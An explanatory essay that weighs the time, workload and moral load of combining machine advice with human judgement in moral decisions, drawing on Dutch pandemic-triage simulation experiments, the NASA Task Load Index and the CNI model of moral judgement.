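# The cost of combining machine advice with human judgement in moral decisions

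## The options: deciding alone, with machine advice, or by machine

In medicine, lending, criminal justice and hiring, many decisions with moral consequences now involve both a person and a machine. The machine may predict an outcome or recommend an action to the person who decides, or it may decide some cases itself and leave the rest to a person. These forms of cooperation fall between two simpler options, in which a person decides without a machine or a machine decides every case according to values that people set beforehand.

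*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the usual reasons for having a person decide with machine advice. Full automation raises safety, ethical and legal worries, and people working unaided can be slow and inaccurate. There is some reason to doubt that advice makes moral decisions faster, because the person has to read it, judge how far to trust it, and then still decide. That work may or may not lead to better decisions.

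### One bed, two patients

For example, a doctor in an emergency unit during a pandemic may have one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. One is 70 and physically fit, and the other is 30 and in poor condition. Both have severe symptoms. The hospital's guidelines give priority to younger patients and to fitter ones.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) uses a conflict of this kind to show how guidelines can fail to settle a decision. Each rule is clear, but they favour different patients, and the doctor could not work out which rule should give way by learning more medical facts. The decision is a moral one here because values conflict and the rules do not resolve the conflict. A patient with mild symptoms in a half-empty hospital also has a lot at stake, but the guidelines are enough to decide that case.

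In most of the tasks that Lai and colleagues list, participants make predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. Allocating the last bed is different, because nothing that happens to the two patients afterwards will prove that the doctor was right to put youth before fitness. A few of the listed tasks are closer to this decision, such as dividing goods fairly or choosing which passengers to move off an overbooked flight. Time also matters morally, because five minutes spent thinking about the last bed delays treatment for everyone else in the queue, and they may deteriorate while they wait.

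In a **manual decision**, the doctor reads both records, compares the patients and gives one of them the bed. No one else sees the case, and the doctor does all the work while deciding.

With **machine advice**, the doctor still sees both patients and decides, but also has the machine's advice to consider. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of triage (sorting patients by need) in which the machine displayed a patient's chances of survival under each kind of care, recommended one, and gave reasons. The recommendations came from ten laypeople, who had assigned care to each patient as if beds were unlimited. The machine recommended their most popular choice, or the next most popular if no such bed was left. If the laypeople had sent both patients to intensive care, the machine would recommend the last bed for each of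 them as long as it stayed free. The doctor would know each patient's chances of survival but would still have to choose between them.

With **divided cases**, the machine assesses every patient, decides the routine cases and leaves the morally difficult ones to the doctor. The doctor now spends some effort before the shift specifying their values for the machine, and the rest during the shift deciding the difficult cases and checking who is responsible for each patient. In the 2021 simulation, the machine proposed the division and the doctor could change it. Van den Bosch and colleagues had the person assign patients to the machine, which passed some of them back.

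Their scoring rule shows which ones. A patient starts with 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms. The machine then adds up five priority values, each between −1 and +1, for age, fitness, profession, gender and family situation, and divides the sum by five. Suppose that neither patient works in healthcare and that the doctor has stated no preference on the social factors, so that the machine takes its age values from the guidelines:

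- the fit 70-year-old scores 3 + (−0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 3
- the unfit 30-year-old scores 3 + (0.5 − 0.5)/5 = 3

When two patients score within half a point of each other, the machine leaves the decision to the doctor. The doctor therefore decides this case, and would decide nearly any case where the two patients are equally ill. The machine would choose between two patients with severe symptoms only if they differed as much as a fit teenager and an 85-year-old in poor condition, who score 3.3 and 2.7.

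Under **full automation**, the machine assesses the patients and decides. The doctor's work is to set the values beforehand and, afterwards, to review what happened and correct the values for next time. The doctor may watch the machine decide, but in the triage simulation could not step in. The 2021 version broke ties by giving the bed to whichever patient came first. The questionnaire about the doctor's values covered age, profession, gender and family situation but not order of arrival, although many people would defend first come, first served as a principle.

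### Team design patterns

The triage researchers took the three arrangements that involve a machine from a notation called team design patterns. Each pattern describes how people and machines split up a task, in terms general enough to reuse in different settings, such as a hospital and a drone unit. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) presents an early set of patterns for moral decisions, with surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples.

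A pattern looks rather like a comic strip, with arrows leading from frame to frame. A dashed arrow marks a delay of days or longer. In each frame, round figures (people) and square ones (machines) hold up blocks that represent pieces of work, blue for ordinary work and red for moral work. Two figures under one block share that work. In the 2021 version, a heart shows how much a machine can do with moral values. A machine that only advises needs no heart, one that divides cases needs half a heart, meaning it can recognise a moral decision but not resolve it, and full automation needs a whole heart.

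The 2020 paper also distinguishes direct work, which brings the team closer to its goal, from indirect work, which only helps the team to function. Supervising a machine, taking over a case from it and following its explanations are all indirect work. A doctor alone with two patients does none of this, which is the simplest reason to expect cooperation to take more work.

Each pattern comes with a list of expected advantages and drawbacks. For the three arrangements in the triage simulation, van der Waa and colleagues predicted the following in 2021:

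| Arrangement | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine advice | People feel in complete control and value the extra information | Advice sways people without their noticing; their workload gets no lighter; under time pressure they ignore explanations |
| Divided cases | A lighter workload leaves more time for the moral cases, over which people feel in control | People no longer make every decision; checking the division and reading explanations take time |
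| Full automation | Decisions come at machine speed, and people can correct the machine's values between rounds | People feel uncomfortable as supervisors and cannot follow every decision |

Machine advice is predicted to increase the doctor's workload because the doctor still makes every decision and must also interpret the machine's explanations. The same authors also suggest that a doctor under pressure can lean on the advice to make deciding easier, which would reduce the workload. They offer all the predictions on their list as hypotheses. Their notation can't test these, because the drawings show who holds up each block of work but not how much effort it takes.

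Two of the warnings from 2020 also concern effort. In one pattern, the person does unrelated work until the machine calls them in for a moral decision, and van der Waa and colleagues feared that the handover could take so long that the decision would come too late. In another, the person supervises a machine that rarely needs them. Having too little to do can make a supervisor drowsy or distracted, and the machine then makes the moral decisions they miss. The researchers also called full automation of moral decisions impossible with the technology of the day. That judgement is now out of date, because members of the group were running a version of full automation in their simulation before the end of the same year, although its points system, which breaks ties by queue order, is far from the capable moral reasoner they had in mind.

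### Automation bias, overreliance and meaningful human control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends, which can save a doctor most of the effort of weighing its advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. Overreliance here has the narrower meaning of following machine advice when it is wrong. Even a doctor who weighs each recommendation carefully will sometimes over-rely in this sense, while one who accepts everything will not do so on a day when all the advice is good.

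Under the same article, the person who oversees such a system must be able to disregard or override its output. Using that power well takes time, because the doctor first has to form their own view. The Act leaves it largely to the companies that supply these systems to make overseers aware of automation bias. According to a legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, this does too little about two causes of the bias, design and context. A crowded waiting room would be an example of such context.

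Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, means that a system responds to the moral reasons of people who can answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into two requirements. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person in the chain of design and use.

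A person's presence alongside the machine is not enough to meet either requirement. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little of it, and much the same is true of a doctor who clicks "accept" on every recommendation. However, van der Waa and colleagues point out that a fully automated system can count as being under meaningful human control, provided that people instructed it beforehand, it acts in line with their values and guidelines, and they feel in control of it.

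### Four premises

One argument for cooperation in moral decisions grants that it is expensive and holds that it is worth it. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Cooperation costs the person more time and effort than a manual decision.
2. Cooperation costs the person more than full automation.
3. Cooperation yields better moral judgement than either.
4. The gain in judgement is worth the cost.

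Any of these can be false while the others are true.

The prediction in the table is only that advice would not reduce the doctor's work, which is weaker than saying that cooperation takes more work than deciding alone. Advice could add very little work, and survival estimates may even spare the doctor a calculation. A machine that takes the routine patients may save more time than it takes to divide the patients, and health professionals who tried this found it faster than working with advice. Cooperation also takes little effort for a doctor who no longer weighs the advice before accepting it. Decisions can be quick in all these cases, so time alone cannot distinguish useful help from automation bias.

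The comparison with full automation seems safer, since a doctor who decides nothing during the shift spends almost nothing on deciding. It depends on what goes into the bill. Somebody has to work out which values the machine should apply, check the results and repeat the exercise when they disappoint. Over ten thousand patients that effort hardly matters per case. For a ward that faces the last-bed problem twice a year it could exceed the cost of having a doctor read some advice on both occasions. (Divided cases offer no such saving, because they need much the same instruction in advance.)

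Complementarity means that a person and a machine together judge better than either does alone, which is a demanding standard. Suppose an expert would approve of the machine's recommendation for 80 patients out of 100, and of the doctor's unaided decision for 70. A doctor who accepts every recommendation scores 80, which beats deciding alone but only equals full automation, and the doctor still spends time reading the recommendations. To score above 80, the doctor has to correct more bad recommendations than they spoil good ones. Dividing the cases between doctor and machine carries a different risk, since a moral decision that the machine mistakes for a routine one may never reach the doctor. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that telling easy cases from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

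Even if cooperation takes longer and improves judgement, it may not be worth the extra time. The improvement may be slight, or the delay may harm patients who are waiting. An ethics committee with a week to spare can spend longer on each case than an emergency unit can. If cooperation turns out to be faster as well as better, the last premise is unnecessary, because there is no extra time to justify. If cooperation does not improve judgement, a hospital might still choose it so that a doctor is accountable for who got the bed, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

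## How the cost and the gain are measured

All four premises compare costs or gains, and the result can depend on how these are measured. Machine advice might save a doctor time but leave them more tired, or increase the number of survivors but lead to more breaches of the guidelines.

### Decision time

**Decision time** is the time a person spends on a case, including reading and checking any advice. It is the easiest cost to record, because software can log when a case opens and when the person decides.

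However, the time someone takes is a poor guide to how much moral thought went into a decision. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, gave people a series of moral dilemmas. They told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and others to go with their gut feeling or, in one experiment, to pause and think about that feeling. People who thought about reasons gave answers that depended more on moral norms, and the time they took did not account for the difference. A doctor who spends an extra minute on a machine's explanation may be looking for reasons or may just be wondering whether a first impression was right, and the log would be the same in both cases.

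### Workload and the NASA Task Load Index

**Workload** is the mental effort that a task demands. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes it more broadly as the burden on a person of doing what the job requires, which can include fatigue and stress. There is no agreed definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a critique from human–computer interaction, cite a review that found 68 definitions.

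Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, which NASA developed to study pilots in automated aircraft. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started with ten possible factors, which people had rated in 16 experiments, and settled on six scales. Participants mark each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. They also compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. In NASA's manual, the overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15.

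Suppose that the doctor with one free bed and two patients gives these answers (the numbers are invented):

| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering did the task take? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 70 | 4 | 280 |
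| Performance | How successful were you, from good (0) to poor (100)? | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to do that well? | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed did you feel? | 60 | 3 | 180 |

The products add up to 1,020, so the doctor's workload is 68. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 55. The gap was just as large in a real study, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), where seven people filled in the whole questionnaire after a task with a chart and averaged 65 with the weights and 52 without. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for people who did only the ratings. Babaei and colleagues describe the short version as the recommended one, but anyone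 comparing two studies should check which version each used.

With either version, the scores are much harder to interpret than minutes. Ratings follow an S-shaped curve as the real workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60. In two studies that Babaei and colleagues cite, participants who had nothing to do but wait still scored 12 and 15. Hart also thought researchers were far from finding a score that would mean "too much" across different tasks. The index is therefore most useful for ranking arrangements that the same people have tried in the same experiment.

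Another problem is that the performance scale mixes some of the gain into the cost, because people who think they did well get a lower workload score. If advice reassured the doctor enough to move the performance rating from 50 to 20 and changed nothing else, the weighted score would fall from 68 to 64, even though the doctor had worked just as hard.

### Work outside the decision

Timing single decisions leaves out the work a person does beforehand to instruct the machine. Van den Bosch and colleagues kept this instruction short in their triage simulation, with at most two questions on each social factor. They later judged this too shallow and suggested slower methods, such as a dialogue about the person's moral beliefs.

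Checking decisions also takes time. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience took three hours, or nearly three minutes per patient, to judge which decisions would comply with the guidelines for the study's 64 patients. A hospital that checked a machine's decisions in the same way would have to pay for similar sessions. Supervising a machine can also be tiring. Hart notes that watching for something that rarely happens seems undemanding but can produce an extremely high workload because it is so boring.

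One cost can therefore fall while another rises. Suppose a shift has 12 routine patients, who take a minute each, and four difficult ones, who take five minutes each. If the cases are divided, the machine decides the routine ones and the doctor spends four minutes checking the division. Each minute takes the doctor 3 units of effort for a routine patient, 4 for checking and 8 for a difficult patient.

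| | Manual decisions | Divided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's total time | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time per patient the doctor decides | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total effort | 196 units | 176 units |
| Average effort per minute | 6.1 units | 7.3 units |

The doctor finishes sooner and does less work overall, but the work is more intense, with no easy patients in between. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates peak, average and accumulated workload. A questionnaire rating depends on all three in unknown proportions, so the doctor might well rate the shorter shift as harder.

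### Is moral load a cost?

**Moral load** is the effort and unease of having to consider and apply moral principles. Calculating a drug dose may be hard without raising any moral question, while turning away one of two patients can take a few seconds and trouble a doctor for weeks. The NASA index may measure some of this load through its frustration question, but none of its questions is about morality.

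Van den Bosch and colleagues measured moral load by asking participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they:

- felt responsible for the patients' well-being
- had to make choices where the guidelines were inconclusive
- had to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life
- felt uncomfortable with some of their choices

A person's moral load is the average of their four ratings. The researchers define moral load as effort, but none of the four statements mentions effort. The first describes something most patients would want their doctor to feel. A lower average may mean that the doctor had clearer cases or felt more at ease with the same choices, but it may also mean that the doctor stopped feeling responsible.

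There is a good case for relieving moral load. Several participants found some of the triage decisions oppressive, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing, even though the patients were fictitious. Suppose two doctors give the bed to the same patient for the same reasons, but only one lies awake over it. The lost sleep doesn't help either patient. A machine that spared the doctor this worry would do some good even if it saved no time.

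On the other hand, unease may be part of noticing what is at stake. A doctor who feels nothing when sending a severely ill patient away may not have seen that there was anything to regret. Some personality research fits this view. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews studies in which people with more concern for others were more sensitive to moral norms, and callous and remorseless people were less so. But these are differences between people, and making a particular doctor more uneasy might not improve that doctor's decisions. In the triage simulation, moral load was lowest under full automation, where several participants also said they felt less involved.

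The two parts of moral load, effort and unease, probably need separate treatment. Reducing the effort of weighing principles is a gain if the decision is just as good. Whether a drop in unease is a gain depends on its cause. A doctor may feel better because the machine supplied a fact that settled the case, which is a real benefit. But if the doctor feels better because they have stopped thinking about the patient who lost the bed, the score falls even though the decision process has become worse.

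### What counts as a better decision

The gain is harder to define than the cost, because people disagree about what makes a moral decision good. One measure is guideline compliance, the share of decisions that an expert judges to agree with the ethical guidelines given for the task. It produces a simple count that a hospital can explain to the public. But guidelines help least in morally difficult cases, and sometimes nobody could comply with them. If four patients are each entitled to a bed and only three beds are free, one patient will go without, whoever decides. The nurse in the triage study judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so the count can't separate careless breaches from unavoidable ones.

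Where guidelines give no answer, researchers can ask whether a decision fits the values the person would still hold after thinking them through. Van den Bosch and colleagues scored a decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated preferences, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. For someone who wanted to favour married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, the ward scored 0 and home treatment scored −1. Even with a much better way of finding out people's values, this standard would have a serious flaw, because people can sincerely hold bad values. A doctor who believes that women deserve less care would get the highest score for acting on that belief.

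Outcomes such as lives saved don't depend on what the doctor believes, but they do depend partly on luck, since a patient can die after an excellent decision. Researchers can reduce that problem by averaging over many patients or by using survival chances instead of actual survivors. A more basic objection is that counting survivors ignores how they were saved. Few people would say a surgeon showed better judgement by killing one healthy patient and using the organs to save five others, even though four more people would be alive as a result.

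Consistency means deciding like cases alike. A researcher could test it without any expert, for example by showing a doctor the same patient twice under different names. But a consistent doctor can still decide badly, for example by refusing a bed to everyone over 60. It is also often unclear which cases are alike. Two patients who differ only in age are alike only if age is irrelevant, so the test depends on an answer to the moral question.

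### Sensitivity to norms and consequences: the CNI model

Psychologists often study moral judgement with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and pulling a lever would send it towards one person instead. They call pulling the lever utilitarian, because it does the most good overall, and refusing deontological, or rule-based, because it respects the norm against killing. Both labels can mislead, because someone may pull the lever out of concern for the five or because they don't much mind killing. People may also refuse for a reason other than respect for the norm, which *To kill or not to kill*, a review of measures of high-stakes moral decisions, describes as not wanting to intervene in events.

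The CNI model separates these possibilities. It uses a person's answers to moral dilemmas to estimate three values between 0 and 1: their sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four variants. In one dilemma, the participant is the director of a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. In two variants, the director can give her a medicine that would stop the virus spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director can let her leave quarantine for life-saving treatment at home, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one variant and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

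A person's answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. Gawronski and Ng stress that these probabilities describe patterns in people's answers and are not claims about what goes on in their minds. The probability of acting for neither reason is R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). As an example, two invented doctors, A and B, both have I = 0.5. Doctor A has C = 0.2 and N = 0.5, and doctor B has C = 0.1 and N = 0.2.

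| Action | Virus | Chance of acting | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine | Deadly | C + R | 40% | 46% |
| Give the fatal medicine | Cramps | R | 20% | 36% |
| Let her travel | Cramps | C + (1 − C)N + R | 80% | 64% |
| Let her travel | Deadly | (1 − C)N + R | 60% | 54% |

Doctor B is only half as sensitive to consequences as Doctor A, but looks more utilitarian if judged by the top row alone, which is the only row with the same structure as the trolley problem. B gives the medicine more often because the norm against killing has less influence on B's answers. This is also why B gives it so often when the virus causes nothing worse than cramps.

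Similarly, real people who score high on psychopathy tend to give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that used the CNI model and found that psychopathy correlated negatively with sensitivity to norms (−0.45) and, more weakly, with sensitivity to consequences (−0.15). *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports that people with internet addiction were less sensitive to norms than a comparison group (0.20 against 0.36), with no significant difference in sensitivity to consequences.

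A shift towards rule-based answers is not a reliable sign of improvement either. In two experiments that Gawronski and Ng review, doing a demanding memory task while answering made people more reluctant to act but did not change their sensitivity to norms or consequences. On a trolley problem, that reluctance would look like respect for the norm against killing. A doctor overloaded with advice might seem more principled for the same reason. So we can't tell whether machine advice improves people's answers just by checking whether it makes them more utilitarian or more rule-based.

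The CNI model can show what kind of change took place, but it doesn't define correct values for C and N. Aiming for the highest possible value of both isn't a safe rule, because the more often consequences settle the answer, the less often norms can. A doctor with C = 1 would give the student the fatal medicine whenever that saved more lives. The estimates also come from a set of 24 or 48 dilemmas, so they can't show whether a single decision about a bed was right.

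### A hard case: keeping the last bed free

Suppose a triage officer has one intensive-care bed left. A patient arrives with severe symptoms but is otherwise fit, and the guidelines entitle this patient to the bed. The officer expects sicker patients soon and sends this one to the ward to keep the bed free. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe many of their participants did this, but their experiment could not confirm it.

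Whether keeping the bed free saves more lives depends on how likely a sicker patient is to arrive. Suppose the fit patient has a 90% chance of surviving in intensive care and 70% on the ward, while a sicker patient would have 60% and 10%. Keeping the bed free lowers the fit patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and raises the sicker patient's by 50 if they arrive. The officer's decision saves more lives on average only if the chance of a sicker patient arriving is above 40%. If nobody comes, the officer has put the fit patient at extra risk without helping anyone, even if the odds favoured the decision.

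The decision is worse when measured by guideline compliance, because it clearly breaches the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that breaking the guidelines for some patients led to better compliance for the group as a whole. I don't think this works in the simple case of one bed and two patients. If both are entitled to the bed, the officer has to refuse one of them, so there is one breach either way. If the sicker patient never arrives, keeping the bed free causes a breach that would otherwise have been avoided. Keeping it free could only reduce the number of breaches if more patients could use the bed later, for example because the fit patient would have stayed in it for a long time.

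Judged by the officer's own values, the decision is better if the officer believes in doing the most good for all the patients, and worse if the officer believes a doctor's first duty is to the patient in the room. Whether the officer is consistent depends on what the officer does with the next fit patient when one bed is left. An earlier patient with the same symptoms may have got a bed when three were free, but this looks inconsistent only if the number of free beds is morally irrelevant.

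In terms of sensitivity to norms and consequences, the officer has put the expected consequences ahead of the norm of caring for the patient who is there, or perhaps just prefers not to commit the last bed. To tell which, we would have to see what the same officer does when no sicker patient is likely to come. Gawronski and Ng also report four experiments in which people were less sensitive to consequences that "might" happen than to ones that "will", so many people in the officer's place would probably give the bed to the patient in front of them.

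## The pandemic triage experiments

Many of the examples so far use a simulated emergency unit from two experiments at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In November 2020 van der Waa and colleagues watched seven health professionals use it and interviewed them. In February 2021 Van den Bosch and colleagues gave a revised version to 21 people without medical training, and measured moral load, guideline compliance and the number of patients who survived. Both teams compared all four arrangements. Neither reported decision time, so the results show how the work felt and how good the decisions were, but not whether cooperation took longer.

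### The experiment with 21 laypeople

In February 2021 the Netherlands was in its second wave of COVID-19. Many people feared that hospitals would soon reach "code black", the point at which they no longer have enough beds for everyone who needs one. Hospitals never reached that point, but there was a heated public debate about who should get priority if they did. Van den Bosch and colleagues assumed that this debate would help participants take fictitious patients seriously.

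The participants were 11 women and 10 men aged 19 to 47, all with higher education. They sat at laptops in groups of three and played the doctor on duty in a unit with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Each round had 16 patients, although the participants knew only to expect between 12 and 20. At least seven of the 16 had to be treated at home unless a bed came free.

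Each patient's card showed a photo of an invented face, a short medical history, symptom severity, fitness, and details such as age, profession and family situation. Participants could see the patients in any order while new ones kept arriving. The instructions warned that patients might get worse or die before the participant decided. Participants were to follow the guidelines as closely as possible, help as many patients as they could, and use their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer.

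Participants first made a round of decisions manually, then answered the questions about their values. The researchers' software used each person's answers to build a personal machine for the round with divided cases and the round with full automation. The three rounds with a machine came in random order, and participants completed the same questionnaire after every round. Before the round with machine advice, the researchers told participants that the advice came from early data on other patients and might contain errors.

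### Scoring a librarian and a nurse

The machine that decided cases used the points system from the example with the last bed. It gave each patient 1 to 3 points for symptoms and added the average of five priority values. Patients who scored at least 3 went to intensive care, those who scored at least 2 but less than 3 went to the ward, and those below 2 went home. If there was no bed at the right level, the patient got the next level down.

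Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who wants to favour older patients, women, married people and healthcare workers. One patient is a single, 28-year-old male librarian, and another is a married, 62-year-old female nurse. Both have moderate symptoms and low fitness. The last column below applies the same rule to the librarian, but for a participant who stated no preferences, so the machine takes its age and profession values from the guidelines.

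| | Librarian | Nurse | Librarian, no stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for symptoms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Family situation | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum divided by five | −0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Score | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Decision | Home | Ward | Ward |

The librarian therefore loses a hospital bed because of the participant's preferences. A single preference can determine who gets intensive care. For example, a man and a woman who are both 50, severely ill and of average fitness would each score 3 by default and qualify. If the participant favours women, the woman scores 3.2 and still qualifies, but the man scores 2.8 and goes to the ward.

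The Dutch doctors' organisations Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG rule out sex, personal relationships and social status as reasons for priority in their official handbook for code black, *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020). They allow age, in the same 20-year bands the machine used, on the grounds that younger people have had less opportunity to live through the different stages of life. But age counts only between patients with the same chance of survival, and only for intensive-care beds. The machine in the experiment added age to every patient's score and used the result for ward beds too. Participants worked with a simplified version of the official guidelines, and a machine that faithfully applied their personal values could easily have broken the full version.

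The machine's rules were also strict for severely ill patients. With no stated preferences, a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness scores 2.9 and goes to the ward, even if all three intensive-care beds are empty. The 2020 version, in which intensive care started at 2.5 points, would have given the same patient a bed. Participants who divided cases with the machine could choose to decide such a case themselves. Under full automation nobody could intervene, which may partly explain its poor results.

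### Results

For each measure, the researchers first tested whether the four arrangements differed at all, and then compared them in pairs. In the table below, a larger test statistic is stronger evidence of a difference. "Unclear" means that a difference of that size had a more than 5% probability of arising by chance.

| Comparison | Moral load (Z) | Guideline compliance (t) | Survivors (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
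| Manual decisions and machine advice | 0.82, unclear | 3.15, advice higher | 7.10, advice higher |
| Manual decisions and divided cases | 0.46, unclear | 5.58, divided higher | 2.26, divided higher |
| Manual decisions and full automation | 2.48, automation lower | 1.57, unclear | 2.03, unclear |
| Machine advice and divided cases | 0.77, unclear | 3.31, divided higher | 2.81, advice probably higher |
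| Machine advice and full automation | 2.86, automation lower | 2.76, advice higher | 8.60, advice higher |
| Divided cases and full automation | 2.91, automation lower | 8.37, divided higher | 4.94, divided higher |

With six comparisons per measure, some may pass the 5% threshold by chance. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by six. Nine of the 13 clear differences in the table would still pass. The other four are the lower moral load under full automation than in manual decisions, the better compliance under advice than under full automation, and the differences in survival between manual decisions and divided cases and between divided cases and advice.

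**Moral load.** The first premise was that cooperating with a machine puts a greater moral load on a person than deciding alone. The ratings show no sign of this, as moral load was about the same in manual decisions, with machine advice and with divided cases. This is fairly weak evidence that the load was equal, because the test used only 19 people's ratings and would often miss a difference of less than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. People may also have grown used to turning patients away, which could have offset any load that advice added in a later round.

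Participants also rated how difficult each round was, and their ratings did not depend on how they worked with the machine. However, this test seems to have compared only the three rounds with a machine, like the parallel tests of how likeable and believable the task was, so it can't be used to judge whether advice made the task harder than deciding alone. The researchers did not use the NASA Task Load Index or any other full measure of workload, so participants who felt no more moral unease may still have done more mental work.

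The second premise, that cooperation is more burdensome than full automation, has stronger support. Moral load was lower under full automation than in any other round, and the differences from advice and from divided cases remain significant at the stricter threshold. But the questionnaire almost guarantees this result. Three of its four statements are about choices the participant made or had to make, such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices". Participants had little reason to agree with these after the machine had made all 16 decisions. Despite the lower load, participants liked full automation least and found it the least believable.

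Over all four rounds, participants and machines complied with the guidelines in 54% of decisions, or between eight and nine patients out of 16. Compliance was highest when participants and machines divided the cases, followed by when participants decided with machine advice. It was lowest when participants decided manually, and full automation was not clearly better. Taken at face value, this supports the third premise, because both kinds of cooperation led to higher compliance than either participants or machines alone.

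The evidence for complementarity is stronger when participants divided the cases with a machine than when they received advice from one. The machine that shared the cases used the same scoring rule that decided every case under full automation, so the experiment shows how well the person and the machine each did alone and together. The adviser was a different machine, which used data about other patients and did not incorporate the participant's values. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report how well following all of its recommendations would have worked, so advice may have helped participants without making them better than the adviser alone.

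**Survivors.** The two forms of cooperation also had the most survivors after one simulated day. The test results suggest that machine advice did best on survival, while dividing the cases did best on compliance. Machine advice may have helped because it gave participants statistics from other patients. Without them, people with no medical training would have had to guess how much intensive care would help someone with severe symptoms and average fitness. If that is why more patients survived, the machine improved participants' medical knowledge, but not necessarily their moral judgement. An experienced doctor might gain much less from the same statistics.

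The survival figures also give indirect evidence about the effect of delay. Since patients could get worse while they waited, slow decisions should have led to more deaths. If reading the advice slowed people down, the delay evidently caused fewer deaths than the advice prevented. This gives some support to the fourth premise, that the gain is worth the cost, but it depends on the simulation's model of health. The researchers made up that model to give plausible feedback and claim no medical validity for it, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how long a real patient could safely wait while someone reads the advice.

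The experiments also measured the health of surviving patients, which was different under full automation than under manual decisions or divided cases. This is a poor measure of how good the decisions were, because the survivors' average health goes up if the sickest patients die.

Advice can also make decisions worse. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a student thesis, describes a similar experiment in which participants did pandemic triage with either a biased or an unbiased adviser. It reports that people neither resisted the bias nor made up for it. Explanations might have helped, but the adviser gave none. The good results for advice among the 21 laypeople therefore hold for an adviser about as good as theirs.

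### Practice, patients and other explanations

The most serious problem with the compliance result is that manual decisions always came first. By the second round, participants knew the screen, the guidelines and roughly how many patients to expect. Van den Bosch and colleagues also describe how participants learned that following the guidelines strictly early in a round left too few beds later. Someone who has learned this will make better decisions in the next round, with or without a machine.

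Practice could even make cooperation appear to beat both alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people deciding alone comply with the guidelines in 45% of cases in their first round and 60% once they have practised, while a machine deciding alone complies in 48%. An adviser that contributes nothing would then seem to raise compliance from 45% to 60%, well above the 48% for full automation. Practice would not improve the fully automated round, because the machine's rule stays the same. Randomising the manual round's position among the others would have removed most of this problem. Alternatively, a second manual round at the end would have shown how much people improved without help.

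Practice is a weaker explanation for why compliance was higher with divided cases than with advice, because those rounds came in random order. But each arrangement had its own set of 16 patients, which was the same for every participant. Although the researchers tried to make the four sets similar, each patient accounts for more than six percentage points of compliance in a round, so two or three unusually easy patients could make one arrangement look much better. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would all see the same easy patients. To rule this out, the researchers would have to rotate the sets, so that some people divided the cases that others decided with advice.

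The standard came from one ambulance nurse, who judged the patients one by one. Another expert might have judged some of them differently. The researchers point out that refusing intensive care to a severely ill patient can breach the guidelines, but so can giving it to a moderately ill one, because a sicker patient may later have no bed. How to weigh these two risks is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers accept that several experts, judging each decision in light of the beds free at the time, would have given a better standard, but this would have taken much more work.

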